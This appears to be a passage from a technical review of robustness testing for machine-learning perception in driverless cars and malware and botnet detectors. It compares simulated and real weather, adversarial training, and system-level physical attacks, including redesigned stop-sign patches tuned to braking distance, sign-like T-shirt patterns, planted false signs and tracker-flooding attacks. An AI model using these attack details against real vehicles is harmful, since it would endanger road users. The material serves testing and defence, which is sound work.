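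The two studies are compatible. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores and report no adjustment for accuracy in clear weather, so their correlation of 0.759 may partly reflect better models doing better everywhere. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study from the same Mannheim research group, found that accuracy on corrupted pictures tends to rise with accuracy on unchanged ones, both for models that label pixels and for models that detect objects. General accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because it should have raised the correlation for fog as well as for snow. The realistic tests also differed. ACDC has an obvious counterpart to a snow filter, whereas ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and there is no particular reason why tolerance of blur or noise should help with those.

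Taori and colleagues also found that no individual artificial test predicted every kind of natural change, though some predicted better than the averages did. Robustness to norm-bounded attacks best predicted robustness to the small differences between neighbouring video frames, which are more like small perturbations than a new set of photographs is. They also caution against treating their results as a reason to stop work on adversarial examples, which they consider a real security problem.

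### Newer comparisons

He et al. tested 23 openly available models on both simulated and real bad weather. Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scored 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points higher than Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion) in simulated rain, snow, night and fog, but 5.2 to 7.4 points lower in all four real conditions. The real videos showed different scenes and came with different questions, so the weather may not be the only cause of the reversal.

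Such reversals are the exception. The overall scores of the 23 models on simulated and real videos have a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. However, scores on the undamaged versions of the simulated videos have a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the real-video scores, so adding the artificial damage did not improve predictions of the models' overall ranking. The simulated total also covers household scenes and camera faults, so a total for driving scenes alone might predict the ranking better.

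Some artificial changes alter how models rank. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranked 11 driving models on clean inputs and again under each of nine corruptions. The order hardly changed with noise or overexposure, but under simulated snow 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order, and one model rose from seventh to second. The simulated-snow test therefore measures something that the clean score misses, but only a comparison with real snow can show whether it matters on the road.

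Different corruptions also test different things. Hasan and Peng compared the effects of 23 corruptions on crowd-counting models. Of the 253 pairs, only eight had a rank correlation of 0.80 or more. An average over many corruptions can therefore hide the result for the one that resembles the conditions in use, so a tester should check each artificial change against its own realistic counterpart.

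### Training on artificial attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues studied whether training a model on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, protects it against realistic ones. They compared three versions of each model: one with ordinary training, one also trained on unrealistic attacks, and one trained on the same number of realistic attacks. They then tested all three against a realistic attack.

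For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and the realistic one was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. For both botnet traffic and Windows malware, the unrealistic attack was PGD. The realistic attack on botnet traffic was FENCE, which keeps the traffic figures consistent. The realistic attack for malware was AIMED, which alters actual program files and runs each one on an isolated computer to check that it still works. The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that each version labelled correctly.

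| Data | Ordinary training | Unrealistic attacks | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News articles | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

On botnet traffic, training with PGD, the artificial attack that takes less compute, worked as well as training with FENCE, the realistic one. It also did less harm to ordinary performance. On the Virut data, a standard measure of how well the detector separates botnet from normal traffic fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after training with PGD, and to 71.9 after training with FENCE. The perfect robustness scores call for some caution, because FENCE follows gradients and would also fail against a model that had only learned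 to mask them, and because the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table.

For text, training on the unrealistic attack gave partial protection. The version trained on TextFooler had an advantage when tested against that attack, but it did nearly as well against PWWS, a different synonym attack. On the tweets, the three versions scored 18.5%, 28.0% and 45.0% against PWWS. These results show that training on synonyms protects against synonym attacks better than training on misspellings does. They don't show whether synonyms are the more realistic threat, and the human judges in Chen and colleagues' study found that misspelt abuse kept its meaning better.

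For malware, the attack that needed little computation was useless. The researchers also tried MoEvA2, an attack whose examples obeyed every rule they had written for valid malware features. Accuracy was then 75.75%, slightly below the untreated model's 76.25%. The examples followed the rules but still didn't resemble the files that AIMED produced.

Raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help either, and training on misspellings for 20 rounds instead of five never matched training on synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, no amount of computing will change that. If so, an engineer with a small budget can quickly find out whether such examples help by trying a few hundred, though the evidence covers only two kinds of data.

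PGD makes 1,500 malware examples in 3 seconds, while AIMED takes almost 19 hours. A gain of 19 percentage points is worth one overnight run. But the running time becomes a serious obstacle if the training method needs fresh attacks in every round, because ten rounds would take nearly eight days.

### Direction and size

To explain why the cheap attacks worked in one case and failed in another, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the two kinds of attack moved each input. If a is the change made by the unrealistic attack and b the change made by the realistic one, the agreement in direction is their cosine similarity:

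cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

It is 1 if both changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For size, the researchers used what they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, x′)

Here D is the distance, x the original input, x̂ its attacked version, and x′ the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wants to imitate. A botnet record with an aggressiveness of 0.5 has moved by half the distance between its original position and the nearest record of normal traffic.

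| Data | Agreement in direction | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware row fits the explanation well. PGD moved the files slightly in one direction, while AIMED moved them much further in another, so a model trained to resist PGD had learned nothing about the region where AIMED's files lay. The exact sizes of these changes are doubtful, because the paper gives MoEvA2 a mean of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629, which is impossible for so few examples of a quantity that is never negative. But the contrast is so large that it would probably remain after any correction.

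Direction and size explain the other rows less well. The two text attacks agreed about as closely in direction as the botnet attacks did, and more closely in size, yet training on misspellings gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues add two observations. Synonym attacks spread over a wider range of inputs than misspellings did, by 72% on positive film reviews, so misspellings left parts of that range uncovered. On the Neris botnet data, both attacks relied most heavily on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so a model that learned to rely on it less resisted both. These are reasonable explanations of known results, but nobody has yet used them to predict which low-compute attacks will protect against realistic ones.

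### Training on simulated weather

The evidence on images is just as mixed. Mohamed and Huang trained object detectors on up to 270,000 street pictures, either clear or with simulated fog, and tested them on photographs of real fog. They used mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects and marks their positions on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector trained only on clear pictures scored highest, at 0.0653, compared with 0.0630 after training on fog of one density and 0.0590 after training on mixed densities.

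All three scores are very low, which suggests that the real photographs differed from the training pictures in more than fog. Training on real fog alone raised the score to 0.2553. Detectors trained first on simulated fog and then on real fog scored lower than that at the usual settings (0.2450 and 0.2487) and slightly higher with training steps ten times as large (0.2567 and 0.2610). In this test, simulated fog could not replace real fog in training, and adding it helped slightly at best.

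Simulated damage helped more in the study by He and colleagues. They trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on questions about artificially damaged videos, and its accuracy rose in real rain, snow, fog and darkness. Part of the gain may come from practice with the question format. Training another copy on the same questions with undamaged videos would show how much. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) also reports better results in real rain, and little change in clear weather, when pictures with synthetic rain made up 9% of the training set.

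He and colleagues also found that a model can score well on artificial changes but poorly on real ones. With large training steps, increasing training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised accuracy on simulated damage from 85.7% to 87.4%, but lowered it on real videos from 77.8% to 75.0%. With much smaller steps, two passes gave almost the same simulated score, 87.3%, and a real score of 81.8%. The simulated test alone could not have distinguished the two-pass versions, although one was nearly 7 points more accurate in real weather.

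### Side effects of adversarial training

Adversarial training with norm-bounded perturbations lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs and can also improve or worsen a model's performance in ordinary weather. In 2019, Ford and colleagues gave evidence that resistance to attacks and resistance to Gaussian noise are linked. The same year, Yin and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training made models more robust to noise but less robust to fog and low contrast.

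The likely reason is that noise and most small perturbations disturb fine detail. A model that learns to resist them relies less on fine detail and more on broad differences between light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken. Fog also lies far outside the perturbation set used in training. In the earlier example of a sign seen through 50 metres of fog, the background brightened from 0.20 to 0.74, a change about 17 times the customary budget of 8/255.

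Taori and colleagues measured the effect on unmodified images. They report effective robustness as well as relative robustness, which is the treated model's accuracy on the new test minus that of the same model without the treatment. The table gives both for adversarially trained models, in percentage points. The video figures are averages, and those for relative robustness cover one common design, ResNet-50. The last row is for a single model.

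| Realistic test | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of several neighbouring video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | +6.7 | −8.5 |
| The same, other videos (YTBB-Robust) | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | +22.7 | +5.7 |

On the videos, the treated models lost less accuracy from frame to frame than their general accuracy would suggest, but they started so much lower that untreated models still gave more correct answers. An operator with no human to catch mistakes cares about correct answers, and so should look first at relative robustness, which compares the accuracy of treated and untreated models on the changed data. On the renditions, the treated models lost less accuracy than expected and also gave more correct answers than untreated models.

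Recent work has not settled this question. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that adversarial training makes models more vulnerable when a misleading clue, such as a typical background, appears with the right answer in most training pictures but not when the model is in use. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped with recordings of bird sounds.

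Current papers often report averages, which can hide a drop in accuracy on particular corruptions. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, compares adversarially trained models by their mean accuracy over the 15 standard corruptions. If accuracy rises by 10 points on each of three kinds of noise, falls by 15 each on fog and contrast, and stays the same on the other ten, the mean does not change. Anyone considering adversarial training for a driverless car should measure accuracy on fog, contrast and noise separately, before and after the training.

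Training on corrupted pictures has narrower effects than training on attacks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), which uses "adversarial" for blurred and noisy training pictures, found that training on either blur or noise improved performance on that corruption but not on the other, and did no harm.

### A check on a small realistic sample

Since the published results vary so much by condition, a tester needs to check the substitute on the system at hand. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of artificial rain for testing vehicles, distinguishes two ways to do this: measuring how closely the simulated conditions resemble real ones, and comparing how the system performs in both. The comparison of performance matters more for choosing or training a model, because the snow filter passed it without looking real. For a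 system that must work in fog, it could go like this:

1. Collect a few hundred labelled photographs in real fog, and clear ones from the same places. Nobody may use them for training or for choosing settings.
2. Gather as many models as possible, including old versions and rival designs. Ten is a reasonable minimum.
3. Run every model on the clear pictures, the simulated fog and the real fog.
4. Compare the rankings. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), which tests synthetic portraits in this way, treats keeping the order of the models as the least that an artificial benchmark must do, and also reports the average gap between the two sets of scores.
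5. Repeat the comparison with the accuracy that each model loses in fog. If the agreement disappears, the simulation was only measuring general accuracy.
6. To judge a training method, train one copy of the model with simulated fog and another with the same number of extra clear pictures, several times each, and compare them in real fog.

Suppose a tester has only five models, with the following accuracy in percent.

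| Model | Simulated fog | Rank | Real fog | Rank | Difference in rank (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 79 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 75 | 3 | 61 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 64 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n models is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. This is weak evidence, despite the high correlation, because five models can finish in only 120 different orders. If the rankings in simulated and real fog were unrelated, all 120 would be equally likely. Eight of them agree with the simulated ranking at least this well, and another eight disagree with it at least as strongly, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero in 16 cases out of 120 (p ≈ 0.13).

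With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the rankings would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the customary threshold. With ten, a rank correlation of 0.8 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But ten near-copies of one model do not count as ten separate models, because they tend to succeed and fail together.

The tester should also consider how much accuracy a wrong ranking would lose. Here A ranks above B in the simulated test but is 4 points worse in real fog. Even that gap may be due to chance. In a sample of 200 photographs, 4 points is a difference of eight. Suppose B alone is right on 14 photographs and A alone on 6. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. More photographs would show which of the two is better, but checking whether the simulation ranks models correctly requires testing more models.

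A small set of realistic attacks can serve the same purpose for malware or network traffic. The tester can measure whether an artificial attack moves inputs in a similar direction to the realistic ones and about as far, then train the model on a few hundred artificial examples and test it on realistic attacks it has not seen. If accuracy does not improve, the next step is to make additional realistic examples rather than additional artificial ones.

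## Measuring failure in the whole system

The operator of a driverless car cannot predict from a model's accuracy on single pictures whether the car will stop at a sign, because several other programs run between the camera and the brakes, and each can compensate for the model's error or make it worse.

### How an error travels

In a typical driving system, a detector looks for objects in each camera image, perhaps 20 times a second. A tracker combines detections of the same object across successive images and gives the object a single position. Some systems also remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

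A tracker usually accepts an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it after enough consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested one tracker that drops a sign after six misses and another that waits for 40. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a sign in 90% of pictures, independently each time. The chance of missing six in a row is 53%, but for 40 in a row it is 1.5%, so the attack could often defeat the first tracker but would rarely defeat the second.

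Errors can also grow as they pass through the system. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception results go straight into planning and control with little or no human oversight. Some cars use a single end-to-end model that turns images directly into steering commands, so no separate tracker smooths out its mistakes.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, define a system-level failure as behaviour that departs from the system's functional or safety requirements. To measure it, a tester needs an outcome that anyone can check, such as a car crossing the stop line, an infected attachment reaching the inbox, or a gate opening for a stranger. The failure rate is then the share of complete runs that end in that outcome, whereas a component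 score usually counts single pictures or files.

The tester also needs to run the system on unchanged inputs. For the simulation study *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) checked 27 driving programs and found only one that stopped fully at stop signs and drove on when there was none. Most of the others ignored stop signs even without an attack, so an attack that hides the signs would look devastating to a tester who hadn't noticed this and harmless to one who had.

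### Stop signs and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car run the sign. They printed altered signs, placed them beside a road, and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away along the path of an approaching car. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands, then used these rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller.

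The five combinations of attack and detector had component-level success rates of 5% to 71%. In simulation at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting, none of them made the car cross the stop line in conditions where it handled an ordinary sign correctly.

The braking distance explains most of this. A car with speed v that brakes at a rate a needs

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is closer than that. The table shows how often the detector YOLO v2 found an ordinary sign and one altered by the attack with the 71% success rate.

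| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign found (%) | Altered sign found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 20–25 m | 0 | 0.1 |
| 25–45 m | 0 | 0 |

The attack reduced detection only in the last 10 metres, when a car travelling at 25 mph should already be braking. Farther away, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

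The table also shows that the 71% is misleading. It averages the miss rate over the nine distance bands, and in five of them the detector hardly ever finds any sign. Calculated the same way, the "attack success rate" for the ordinary sign is 66%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. Earlier attacks optimised their patterns for signs of many apparent sizes, treating each size as equally likely. But when a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign looks small for most of the way, and the number of images showing it at apparent size s is proportional to 1/s². The new method weights the sizes accordingly and concentrates on the relevant distances, from the farthest point at which the detector works down to the braking distance.

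| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Runs with a violation, original attack (%) | Runs with a violation, redesigned attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 | 0 | 100 |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, which the component score would not have predicted. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 has a component success rate of 62%, lower than the original attack's 71% on YOLO v2, yet it caused a violation in every run at 35 mph.

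One of the original attacks did cause violations when the simulated car braked gently. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needed 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and the attack caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. It caused none when the car braked hard. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt led to a collision in 47% of runs, although the comparison did not include an ordinary T-shirt.

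The simulation may also have made the original attacks look weaker than they are. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of the video frames, the simulation dropped each detection at random with a 60% chance. Real misses tend to come in streaks because neighbouring frames share the same light and angle, and long streaks cause a tracker to drop a sign.

### Four commercial cars

Much of the same team later tested printed signs on real cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they built three published attacks against two openly available detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

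Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both. These five pairs of car and sign, combined with three attacks and two source detectors, give 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times and counted the attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when its driver needed it.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked. In the original papers, the three attacks had carried over to unfamiliar detectors 51.6% of the time on average. The published rates also did not predict which attack would do best. The attack with a rate of 89.8% failed in all ten of its combinations, while the one with a rate of 18.9% succeeded in one.

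Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and the attack worked all three times there. An average of 6.7% therefore poorly describes the risk for anyone who owns that model. The results also don't show that the other three cars are safe, because the researchers tried only attacks built on other people's detectors, and three failures per combination don't rule out a substantial success rate.

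The study tested driver-assistance functions that show a sign on the dashboard. It measured failure of the complete sign-recognition system but did not test whether a car would drive through a junction on its own.

### Cars that remember signs

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, covered it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were visible. These cars had stored the sign with its position and discarded it only after passing that position. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

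Memory of this kind makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. A false sign has to work only once. If the chance of success at moment i is pᵢ, and the moments are independent,

chance of hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

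Suppose a car checks for a sign ten times as it approaches, and an attack's chance of working is independent each time. An attack that hides a sign must work on every check, so if it has a 90% chance each time, it succeeds overall with a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once, so even with a 10% chance each time, it succeeds with a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A tester who averaged success rates over individual pictures would rate the first attack nine times as strong as the second.

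Consecutive pictures are seldom independent. If sunlight makes a printed pattern ineffective in one picture, the pattern will probably be ineffective in the next one too. The table shows the same two attacks with different degrees of dependence.

| Ten moments | Hiding a sign, 90% each time | Planting a sign, 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 35% | 65% |
| Two independent groups of five identical moments | 81% | 19% |
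| All identical | 90% | 10% |

The more closely an attack's results on successive pictures are correlated, the closer its overall result is to its score on a single picture. The overall result can't be calculated from a per-picture average alone, so the tester has to count complete approaches to the sign. These should differ in light, weather and position, since ten drives in the same five minutes of sunshine may provide little more evidence than one.

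Designers can adjust the trade-off between storing false signs and missing real ones, but they cannot eliminate it. If the car stored a sign only after detecting it at at least two of the ten moments, and the moments were independent, the chance of storing a false sign would fall from 65% to 26%, but the chance of hiding a real one would rise from 35% to 74%.

Wang and colleagues used formulas of this type to reassess published attacks, assuming full knowledge of the detector. The hiding rate fell from 57% to 7% for one attack, from 87% to 45% for another and from 48% to 5% for a third. They multiplied the chances as if the moments were independent, so the new rates are probably too low.

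Memory does not explain all the rooftop results. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The test speed may also have mattered. The car park allowed only 5 mph, at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 35 mph it takes about three seconds and has far fewer chances to detect and store the sign, so an attack that failed on the roof might work on a road.

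Tests on other cars give some support to the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that printed patterns made false signs appear on the displays of two commercial cars in 97% of attempts. The researchers drove past each pattern ten times and cleared the car's memory between runs; otherwise, one success could have counted several times.

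### When small errors cause large failures

Component scores overstated the danger in the stop-sign studies, but a study on a real car found that they can either overstate or understate it. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026) applied 72 artificial changes to recordings of a Volkswagen's sensor data. They then applied the changes that ran fast enough while the car drove itself along a city street at 20 km/h. They tested two driving systems, one that steers directly from camera pictures and one that detects objects with a laser scanner (LiDAR) and then plans a path around them.

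For the camera system, steering error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road. For the laser system, the share of lost detections had a correlation of 0.40. The recordings were a poor way to find the worst changes. None of the camera system's five worst cases on recordings was among its five worst on the road, and for the laser system, two of the five were.

Some of the mismatches are striking:

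- A filter that keeps only fine detail barely affected the camera system's steering on recordings, but at full strength it led to a collision near the end of the route. Simulated raindrops caused eight times the average error on recordings, and the car completed the route.
- Randomly removing laser points cost the other system 26% of its detections, and it still finished at every strength. Impulse noise, which throws a few points far from their true positions, cost it 3.5%, and it failed at every strength.

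Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that many of the laser system's failures came from flickering, in which parked cars briefly vanished from its detections and then reappeared. Even in difficult runs, the system detected at least 94% of nearby vehicles on average, but the planner kept changing its path as cars flickered and never settled on a safe one. An average detection rate does not show whether a car disappeared once for a second or flickered throughout the drive.

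A driving model's steering also affects the images it receives next. A steady heading error of one degree puts a car about a metre off course after 60 metres. The camera images then show the street from an unfamiliar position, which may cause further errors. In a test on a recording, the next image is the same whatever the model does, so small errors cannot build up and the model cannot correct them.

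The 119 drives covered dozens of changes at several strengths, so most of these results come from one drive each. With more repetitions, some of the contrasts might disappear, though probably not the weak overall correlation.

*Dynamic Deception* shows how much the timing of errors can matter. In a simulator, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues replaced a stop sign at a junction with pedestrians wearing T-shirts with a flower pattern designed to look like a stop sign to a detector. Two standing pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern, caused an average of 26 false stop-sign reports per run, but the car never stopped in ten runs. When they walked alongside the car, the average fell to 22, yet the car stopped in five of ten runs. The researchers think that the moving pattern stayed in view longer and slowed the car before the junction.

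The evidence for the designed pattern is weaker than the evidence for movement. With an ordinary picture of the flower, the car stopped in three runs out of ten, and ten runs are too few to distinguish three stops from five. It also stopped once for two pedestrians in plain shirts. The ordinary flower is more worrying in one respect, because a car could stop for one without any attack.

A system can also fail even when its detector eventually gives the right answer. The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues includes SlowTrack, an attack that floods the tracker with imaginary objects until the software falls behind. The car then reacts too late, and the attack caused crashes in 95% of cases. A test that compares labels without measuring response time would miss this failure. A test that only looks for detector errors would miss it too, as the knocked-over stop sign shows.

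### What research has covered

Research on complete systems is still a small part of the field. To build their taxonomy, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers on attacks against autonomous vehicles published from January 2017 to January 2024. They found 9,748 and, after several rounds of filtering, kept 21 that tested attacks on a learned model and reported what the vehicle then did.

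Eighteen of the 21 papers concern cars and three concern drones. The search terms included ships, spacecraft and farm machinery, but no paper on these met the criteria. Most of the attacks target perception or end-to-end models. One targets planning, and none targets the learned parts of localisation (working out where the vehicle is) or low-level control. Most researchers tested in simulation, and in all but four papers they assumed full knowledge of the model under attack.

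The 21 papers cannot show how often a component error becomes a system failure, because the reviewers left out papers that reported no failure of the vehicle. A literature made up of successful attacks will make the whole system look fragile, just as a component score can. The taxonomy is more useful for showing which systems have been studied. There are hardly any published results on delivery ships or drone navigation, so anyone testing these needs to budget for original experiments.

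### Replay, simulation and real cars

A tester can measure a driving system in three main ways.

| Method | What happens | Main strength | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The system processes recorded sensor data, with or without changes | Cheap and repeatable, with real pictures | The system's actions do not affect what it sees next |
| Closed-loop simulation | A virtual car acts on the system's decisions and sees the results | Many dangerous runs at no risk | The pictures, physics or errors may be unrealistic |
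| Real car | The complete vehicle drives on a track or road | Real sensors, brakes and delays | Few runs, low speeds and changing conditions |

Replay is a good way to find software faults and to check timing on the car's own computer. Lambertenghi and colleagues allowed 33 milliseconds to change each camera picture and 200 for each laser scan. Most camera changes were fast enough, but the most detailed snow simulation took about 35 seconds per scan, so the team used a simpler, less realistic one for the drives. Testers who want the more realistic snow have to add it to recordings.

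A tester who uses replay to choose which changes to try in a real drive should also try a random sample of the changes that appeared harmless, because the recordings predicted the worst cases so poorly. If some of these changes cause failures, the cut-off was too strict.

In simulation, the car's actions affect what its cameras record next, as they do on the road. The tester can also log every stage of the system and find out which one stopped an error. If the car stops at a stop sign only because its tracker keeps the sign in memory when the detector misses it, the result no longer applies after an engineer shortens that memory. The same scenario can turn out differently from run to run, even with identical settings, because a small difference in one image affects the next, so a single simulated drive is no more conclusive than a single real one.

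Developers have tried to make simulated tests more realistic. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a platform that simulates the traffic and uses an image generator to produce the driving model's camera images. *MetAdv* (2025) connects a simulation to physical vehicles, so real hardware carries out the commands. Either approach can introduce new errors, and testers need to run the unchanged scenario through the same setup to find them.

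Tests on real cars can answer questions that simulation cannot, but they are slow. In the commercial-car study, three passes for each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, and the researchers worked only on sunny afternoons to keep the light within a narrow range. They estimated that 30 passes per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Because track time is scarce, it makes sense to repeat a few scenarios that the simulated car passed and a few that it failed, at the speeds the car will actually drive. If the results differ, the tester should correct the simulator before relying on the thousands of simulated runs that nobody can repeat on a track.

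Tests on a real car can also show whether training on artificial changes has helped. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera system with artificially altered pictures, then drove both versions on a wet road, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, and into low sun. The retrained version completed all 12 drives, and the original completed one. Both versions had been trained on the test street, and there was no third version trained on the same number of extra ordinary pictures, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the alterations. It is still direct evidence that training on crude artificial changes can make a complete system safer in real conditions, even though the same changes poorly predicted which conditions would make it fail.

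## Turning test results into a claim about unattended operation

The retrained Volkswagen completed all 12 of its drives in bad conditions. Before an operator runs such a car without human supervision, someone has to decide what this result implies about the thousands of drives that follow.

### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No failure exists in a stated set of changes | A mathematical proof, or a test of every change in the set | An attacker who cannot go outside the set |
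| A stated search found no failure | A record of the methods, the searcher's knowledge and the number of attempts | An attacker whose options have no complete description |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate | Enough runs drawn at random from the conditions of use | Weather, wear and other natural changes |

A tester can try every possible change only when the set of changes is small. If a camera has 256 exposure settings, for example, a tester can try them all on one scene. When the set is too large to test in full, the claim that no failure exists needs a proof.

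A failure rate is a suitable measure of robustness to weather, because conditions such as fog occur regardless of where a system is weak. It is less suitable for attacks, because attackers look for weak points. When testers search for weak points and find none, they show only that a certain amount of effort was not enough, so readers can learn almost nothing from a report that doesn't state how much effort the testers made.

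### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness (PR) is the chance that a model still gives the correct answer after a random change:

PR(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here x is the input, y its correct answer and f the model. The change δ comes from a stated probability distribution over changes no larger than γ. If a model labels a picture correctly after 990 of 1,000 random changes, its estimated PR for that picture is 99%.

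*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on seven image datasets, using 229 trained models. The table gives results for one network design on CIFAR-10, in percent, and the training time in seconds per pass through the data. "Tail-weighted noise" draws 20 random changes per picture and concentrates on the most damaging ones. The hybrid method uses PGD to look for regions where every change causes an error.

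| Training | Unchanged pictures | AutoAttack | PR, changes up to 8/255 | PR, changes up to 0.12 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| Tail-weighted noise | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 27 |
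| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 160 |

The ordinary model withstood almost 98% of small random changes, but AutoAttack found a damaging change for every picture. Reporting only the random-change score would badly mislead a buyer worried about attackers, while reporting only the AutoAttack score would make the model look useless against sensor noise.

Adversarial training improved PR more than training on noise did, even when the test noise was the same kind as the training noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve PR.

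That conclusion needs correcting for an unattended system, because PR counts only pictures that the model labelled correctly before they were changed, and the adversarially trained models start with fewer of those. Multiplying PR by the accuracy on unchanged pictures gives roughly the share of all pictures that a model gets right under random changes. For changes up to 8/255, this share is 93% after noise training and 84% after PGD training. For changes up to 0.12, about four times as large, it is 66% and 80%. An operator who expects only slight noise and no attackers would do better with noise training, which also takes a tenth as long as PGD training.

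Adversarial training also had a larger gap between results on training pictures and on new ones. For changes up to 8/255, the gap was 11.4 percentage points with PGD and 4.8 with noise. Tests on training pictures would therefore overstate the performance of an adversarially trained model more.

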